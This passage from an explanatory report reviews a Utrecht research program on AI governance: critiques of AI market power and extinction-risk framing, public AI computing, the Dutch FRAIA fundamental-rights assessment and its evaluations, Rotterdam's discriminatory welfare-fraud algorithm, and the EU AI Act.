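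Hummel also expects these companies to turn their models into platforms, as Apple and Google did with mobile operating systems. A company could keep its position even if it gave a model away. Google, for example, could still steer those who build on its model through its developer tools. A company can also see which applications succeed and then compete with them, as Hummel says Amazon does with sellers on its marketplace.

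She wrote before legislators had settled the final text, and part of her objection no longer holds because the Act now puts duties directly on model developers. Those duties began in August 2025, a year before the main rules for high-risk systems were due. Amendments have since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems in regulated products, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

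Her point about market power still holds, because a company can document its model perfectly and yet decide what a school pays for it and when to withdraw it. Hummel considers using the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restrains large platforms. The law's threshold is 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users, and Hummel points out that it is hard to count the users of a model that other companies have built into their own products.

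### The dispute over extinction risk

Ferrari ends his chapter by arguing that oversight should rest on the material properties of AI systems rather than "speculative ideas about human extinction". He fears that people who see AI as an existential risk will treat it as an inescapable force, beyond democratic negotiation. He also notes that companies use terms such as "superintelligence" when they lobby policymakers. In the 2023 article, van Dijck and her coauthors take a milder position, preferring to see AI systems as "negotiable objects" rather than "mysterious forces that pose existential risks for humanity".

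His conclusion doesn't follow from the danger. He compares AI with aircraft, which can't enter the market until regulators approve their parts. Regulators have that power largely because aircraft can crash. People who believe a technology might kill them can still insist on deciding whether and how anyone may build it.

Fear of catastrophe has so far helped to justify inspection. Researchers who worry about catastrophe have asked for much the same powers as Ferrari did. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on governments to make developers give outside auditors full access to their most advanced models, including the ability to fine-tune them. The AI Act also ties its strictest duties for general-purpose models to systemic risk, and the code of practice counts loss of human control among those risks.

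Ferrari's worry about attention is easier to defend, because legislators have limited time and a debate about superintelligence can crowd out one about copyright or market power. But inspectors need access to many of the same files whether they are looking for a dangerous capability or for bias.

### Public money for AI computing

Ferrari's later work shifts from models to the computers that train them. *The infrastructural state* (Ferrari, 2024), presented at a conference, proposed treating large-scale AI computing as a public utility. One of its examples was MareNostrum 5, a publicly funded supercomputer in Barcelona that cost €202 million.

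He, Van Dijck and Van den Bosch then proposed "conditional computing" in a chapter of Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem*. They argue that a government that pays for AI infrastructure should attach public conditions to what it buys and to how others use it. Their model is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs on hydropower. Its AMD chips work with open-source software, whereas Nvidia, the leading chip supplier, keeps its software closed. They also cite the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, for which British public money came with a commitment to not-for-profit supply.

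The proposal applies the program's idea of negotiation to a case where the public side has something to offer. The three argue that the EU is a major buyer of computing equipment and can use its orders to influence suppliers. Ferrari's later figures make this look optimistic. According to his 2026 slides, the EU's 15 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, have a total of about 25,000 AI processors, while Meta and OpenAI each have more than a million. A supplier with customers of that size does not need to accept European conditions. LUMI's success also has limits, since AMD is an American company too.

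Control becomes harder still when private investors provide most of the money. The EU plans five much larger "gigafactories" and will pay at most 17 percent of their construction costs. The host country will match that share, and private companies will cover the remaining two-thirds and all the running costs. In return, the companies will get most of the computing capacity, according to *The AI Gigafactory* (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, 2026), which reports on an expert discussion held that March. Ferrari said there that the EU was betting on very large language models at the expense of smaller systems and other designs. He called the plan "a spectacle" that lets politicians say they are doing something about AI.

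According to his Utrecht University profile, Ferrari now has a personal grant from NWO for his research on conditional computing, so his work on the subject has continued beyond his prize-funded post.

### Which platform concepts still fit

The tree comes from research on online platforms, and other scholars have asked how well such ideas suit AI. In *The Platformization of Everything*, Helmond (2026) argues that "platformization" has lost precision because people use it as a synonym for digitization. She redefines it as making an activity or field "platform-ready". A library digitizes its books by scanning them, but on her definition it platformizes them when it reshapes the collection to suit a particular platform.

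Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *From the Platform Society to the AI Society*, argue that AI grew out of the platform economy but works differently. Companies still profit by owning what others depend on, though they establish their monopolies by other means. Platforms mainly used data to predict what people would do, while language models generate text and ideas, so researchers who use them come to depend on private companies for part of their thinking. Social media companies exert political influence by deciding which posts people see, whereas AI companies can shape what their models will generate at all, which Törnberg and Uitermark call "alignment politics".

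If they are right, fine-tuning data deserves more attention. Public debate has focused on the original training data, mostly because of copyright and privacy. But developers use fine-tuning to shape much of how a chatbot answers a question about abortion or immigration, and the AI Act gives the public no right to see the examples they use.

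## Judging algorithms in public services, and the program's assessment of itself, 2021–2026

Public bodies have more control over an algorithm they commission than over a chatbot from OpenAI. They can set its purpose, inspect it and decide against using it. Utrecht researchers developed two procedures to help them decide: the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA) and the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). Officials value FRAIA for the discussions it starts, but consultants who examined ten completed assessments in 2026 rated only four highly.

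The program's 2025 book contains an interview about FRAIA and a study of a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam. Van Dijck and colleagues drew the contributors from a network of forty to fifty Utrecht researchers and divided the book into parts on platforms, AI and public values. Some chapters are far from Van Dijck's own field, such as Gabriël van Rosmalen's on worker-owned platforms and Machiko Kanetake's on the EU's export controls for spyware. Others deal with public institutions. Niels Kerssens and Karin van Es, for example, discuss how schools can act together to gain control over their teaching as well as their data.

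### How FRAIA works

Civil servants use DEDA to work through the ethical questions in a data project they are planning or already running. FRAIA focuses on fundamental rights, the rights that constitutions and treaties protect.

Janneke Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights law at Utrecht, explains the origins of FRAIA in her interview in the 2025 book. Around 2020, Dutch officials knew that algorithms could threaten privacy but had thought little about discrimination. The debate over SyRI, the fraud-detection system that Van Dijck also criticized, changed that. The Ministry of the Interior asked Gerards for an inventory of the rights at risk and then for a practical tool, which she developed in 2021 with Schäfer, Iris Muis and Arthur Vankan of the Data School. Because the ministry commissioned it, FRAIA is not a product of the Spinoza Prize.

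The English edition, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (Government of the Netherlands, 2022), has four parts. In the first three, a team discusses why it wants the algorithm, what data and calculations the algorithm involves, and how officials will use the results. The fourth part covers rights. The second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and recommends a group of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. It suggests about five hours of meetings, plus time for the lawyer's research.

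The team examines rights in six steps:

1. **List the rights affected.** Officials usually think of privacy, according to Gerards, but overlook non-discrimination and procedural rights. The developers therefore supply a long list.
2. **Apply specific law.** The team checks whether the algorithm meets any conditions in data protection law, equal-treatment law or other legislation.
3. **Estimate the seriousness.** This depends on how important the affected part of the right is and how much of it would remain. A far-reaching limit on something close to human dignity or personal autonomy is serious. A small limit on a less important aspect is light.
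4. **Test effectiveness.** The team asks how likely the algorithm is to achieve its stated aims. The more serious the infringement, the more certain this has to be.
5. **Test necessity and seek milder means.** Another policy might work as well, or a change to the algorithm might reduce the harm.
6. **Weigh rights against aims.** The team compares what the algorithm would achieve with what it would damage, and writes down its reasons.

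In the 2026 version, teams estimate seriousness and test effectiveness and necessity only where legislation or case law has not settled the matter. If the algorithm fails one of those tests, they redesign it. The final weighing now has its own part, which also covers costs and environmental effects. Gerards and colleagues admit that this weighing can never be fully rational, because people have no common measure for savings and privacy. The team advises, and a senior official or politician decides and explicitly accepts or rejects the remaining risks.

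Gerards compares the process to a judge's work. An official's intuition that an algorithm is a good idea can look less convincing once the official has to write down why. Gerards says this guarantees a process that most people can accept, but not a good outcome.

### Rotterdam's fraud score

From 2018 to about 2021, Rotterdam used an algorithm to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Gerwin van Schie, Laura Candidatu and Diletta Huyskes analyze the algorithm in a chapter of the 2025 book and list it among eight discriminatory systems that Dutch government bodies have used. The Spinoza Prize supported Van Schie's work on the chapter.

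The consultancy Accenture trained the model on known fraud cases, using 315 indicators that ranged from age and language skills to hobbies and caseworkers' personal judgments. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated roughly the top 10 percent. The chapter reproduces some of the indicators from a letter by the responsible alderman:

| Indicator | Relative importance (age = 100) | Removed in 2021 |
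|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that prevent work | 7.33 | Yes |

These figures measure how much the model relied on an indicator, but do not show whether that indicator raised or lowered the score. The evidence for that comes from Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who tested the model on realistic profiles. A non-Dutch mother who was short of money ranked among the highest risks, and ranked even higher if she was young and spoke little Dutch.

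Social disadvantage became a sign of fraud in two ways. First, the indicators mostly described people's circumstances. The model had data on illness and care for relatives, but not on how much welfare someone received or whether she was entitled to it. Illness and caring can be good reasons for missing an appointment or not working, yet Van Schie and colleagues report that several such indicators raised the score. Second, the city could train the model only on fraud it had found. If officials had investigated migrant mothers more than other people, they would have found more fraud among them, and the model would have learned to rank similar women highly.

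The changes in 2021 did not fully solve the problem. The city removed the indicator for sex but kept the age at first childbirth, calculated from the ages of a mother and her oldest child. Only mothers have this figure, so the model still had information about sex.

Van Schie and colleagues argue that the algorithm continued an older pattern. Since the 1970s, Dutch governments have increasingly tied welfare to work and personal responsibility. They also cite the historian Chelsea Schields, who found that publicly funded research in that decade linked Black family structures and single motherhood to dependence on welfare. Rotterdam's indicators resemble these ideas, which suggests a connection but does not establish that the ideas determined which indicators were chosen. Accenture may simply have used whatever the city had on file, though those files would still reflect what earlier caseworkers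 had thought worth recording.

They advise reading an algorithm's list of indicators before using it and comparing the list with the history of the policy. This takes less work than a statistical test, and a city can do it before anyone comes under investigation. They criticize both DEDA and FRAIA for barely addressing that history. The 2026 version of FRAIA includes questions about bias and affected groups, but none about whom a policy has disadvantaged in the past.

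### FRAIA applied to Rotterdam

FRAIA did not exist when Rotterdam introduced its model. The following application is therefore an illustration, and the answers are inferences from the chapter.

| Step | What a Rotterdam team would have had to consider |
|---|---|
| Rights affected | Equal treatment, privacy, social security and the ability to contest a decision |
| Specific law | Whether the city could lawfully use sex, and whether the language indicators discriminated indirectly by origin |
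| Seriousness | How much an investigation harms an innocent person; probably serious, because the model singled out people by sex and origin |
| Effectiveness | Whether the score found much more fraud than random checks |
| Necessity | Whether random checks, or data on payments and entitlement, would have worked as well |
| Weighing | Whether any extra fraud found justified investigating people partly because of illness or motherhood |

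The model should have failed on effectiveness. According to the city's own audit documents, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, it was "little better than random sampling". Random checks would have worked almost as well without concentrating on young migrant mothers.

A more accurate model would have been harder to judge, because it could have passed the effectiveness test while still selecting many of the same women. The team would then have had to decide whether finding more fraud justified treating them unequally. Under FRAIA, the team would have had to give reasons, but the city could still have gone ahead.

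### How well officials use it

Two studies have examined FRAIA in practice. In one, the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in action* (2024), Straatman, Muis and colleagues drew lessons from 15 algorithms at Dutch government bodies. It reports that participants were often skeptical beforehand but were "always positively surprised". They also found it hard to get everyone together and wanted fewer questions. Muis had helped develop FRAIA, so the study was not an independent test.

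The second study, by the consultants Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), was more critical. They examined ten completed assessments from five organizations, all using the first version, and checked whether the answers addressed the questions. Four were thorough, but the other six had many gaps, irrelevant answers or answers consisting only of keywords. Across all ten, 35 percent of the answers in the part on rights were incomplete.

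Teams left the necessity test unfinished more often than any other, usually because they had not looked into alternatives or ways to reduce harm. To justify effectiveness, some teams said only that the algorithm improved on the old method. Many described its effects from the organization's point of view instead of the citizen's. In three cases, Blijden and colleagues could not tell what problem the algorithm was meant to solve, so no one could judge whether it was necessary.

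Gerards suggested that FRAIA might work well because the people using it were motivated volunteers, and that making it mandatory could cause fatigue and turn it into a "paper tiger". But the ten assessments also came from volunteers. The ministry had invited dozens of organizations, and the five that responded may have been unusually interested in the subject or confident of their work. If so, the average FRAIA could be worse. Motivation doesn't seem to be enough without expertise. Most of the five had no human rights lawyer, and their privacy assessments, for which they had more experience and official guidance, were consistently better.

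All five organizations nevertheless said that FRAIA had started an ethical discussion that they had previously had much less or not at all. But a team may discuss the ethics well and still document them poorly, and a citizen who wants to contest an algorithm, or a judge who hears her case, can use only what the team wrote down.

FRAIA had more influence on algorithms still in development than on those already in use. Organizations described assessing an algorithm already in use as "overdue maintenance", because the participants had not designed it and could change little.

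In the 2026 version, the developers addressed some of these complaints by moving the explanations to a separate document and simplifying many questions. The new version still has 68 numbered questions before the final weighing, compared with 57 in the whole first version, although a team can skip up to 13 of them. Some teams will now skip the detailed necessity test, the one earlier users most often left incomplete, and consider necessity only briefly at the end.

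Gerards said in her interview that FRAIA's questions would remain largely the same for generative AI systems such as ChatGPT. But the version she later coauthored warns that a team usually cannot find out what data an outside supplier used or what biases the model has. A public body may therefore ask the right questions and be unable to answer them, which is why Ferrari's demand for inspection matters here too.

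### What the law requires

FRAIA is not compulsory in the Netherlands. The lower house of parliament passed motions in 2022 and 2023 asking the government to require it, but these did not make it law. Ministries and other central government bodies agreed in 2022 to assess how new high-risk AI systems affect human rights. They may use FRAIA "or a comparable instrument", according to a government letter to the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025).

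Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and private organizations that provide public services, to assess how certain high-risk AI systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. Gerards says this provision is based on FRAIA and credits the Dutch Green politician Kim Sparrentak with winning the European Parliament's support for an assessment.

This duty is among the postponed high-risk rules and begins on December 2, 2027, under the timetable in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

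Article 27 requires less than FRAIA. An organization must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, whom it may affect and what harm it may do. It must also explain how people will supervise the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It does not have to show that the system is necessary or that no milder alternative exists, so a city could comply without establishing whether it needs the algorithm.

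According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the Dutch government offers the new FRAIA as a way to fulfill the duty, and FRAIA's developers have marked the relevant questions. FRAIA also covers simpler algorithms outside the AI Act if they have legal consequences for people or affect how the government classifies them. A team's discussion can raise the suspicion that a model discriminates, but finding out requires testing the model. For a statistical test, organizations can use a Dutch technical agreement on bias in profiling algorithms, which Digital Government announced in July 2026.

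### Meijer's eight questions

The book ends with an assessment by Albert Meijer, one of the program's four founders. He is more critical than one might expect from an insider, and finds the overall picture "still highly fragmented". The praise from outside scholars printed at the front of the book is promotional.

Meijer proposes to connect the research through eight questions about public values and legitimacy, meaning that people accept how an organization pursues those values. Government appears twice because it both provides services and regulates others.

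| Who acts | Public values | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1. Do they produce the values we want? | 2. Do we accept how they function? |
| Civil society | 3. Does it produce the values we want? | 4. Do we accept how it functions? |
| Government as service provider | 5. Do its services produce the values we want? | 6. Do we accept how it provides them? |
| Government as regulator | 7. Does regulation make others produce the values we want? | 8. Do we accept how it regulates? |

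The two columns can conflict. A police force might use digital technology to make a city safer while invading people's privacy. The rows are also connected, since a society that dislikes what companies produce can regulate them more strictly or give the task to a public body or an association.

Meijer discusses Rotterdam under the sixth question, because discrimination undermined the legitimacy of a public service. The case also belongs under the fifth, since the model found hardly more fraud than random selection would have. It also shows a problem with the word "we" in his questions, which do not specify whose acceptance counts. Most residents were never investigated and might have accepted the system, but the mothers it singled out would not have. Meijer partly addresses this by including non-discrimination in his idea of legitimacy.

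He identifies four gaps for future research:

1. **The division of labor.** Researchers need to connect their studies of particular markets to the larger choice between stricter regulation, public services and civil society.
2. **Civil society.** Linux and Wikipedia show what nonprofit groups can achieve, but such groups still have a marginal role. Meijer wants to know why. The slow progress of PubHubs is a case that researchers could study.
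3. **Standards for public services.** Critics have shown how risk scores can harm people, but governments also need to know when and how they may use AI. FRAIA helps a team assess one algorithm at a time. It does not settle whether a welfare office should score its clients at all.
4. **Regulation in practice.** Laws such as the AI Act have to become daily work for regulators, and the book contains little research on how that happens.

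Meijer calls his analysis "crude" and does not work through every chapter systematically. His framework sorts the findings by subject but has no method for combining them into an overall judgment. He therefore calls for another book to "connect the dots". In July 2026, Utrecht University still listed GDS as a focus area.
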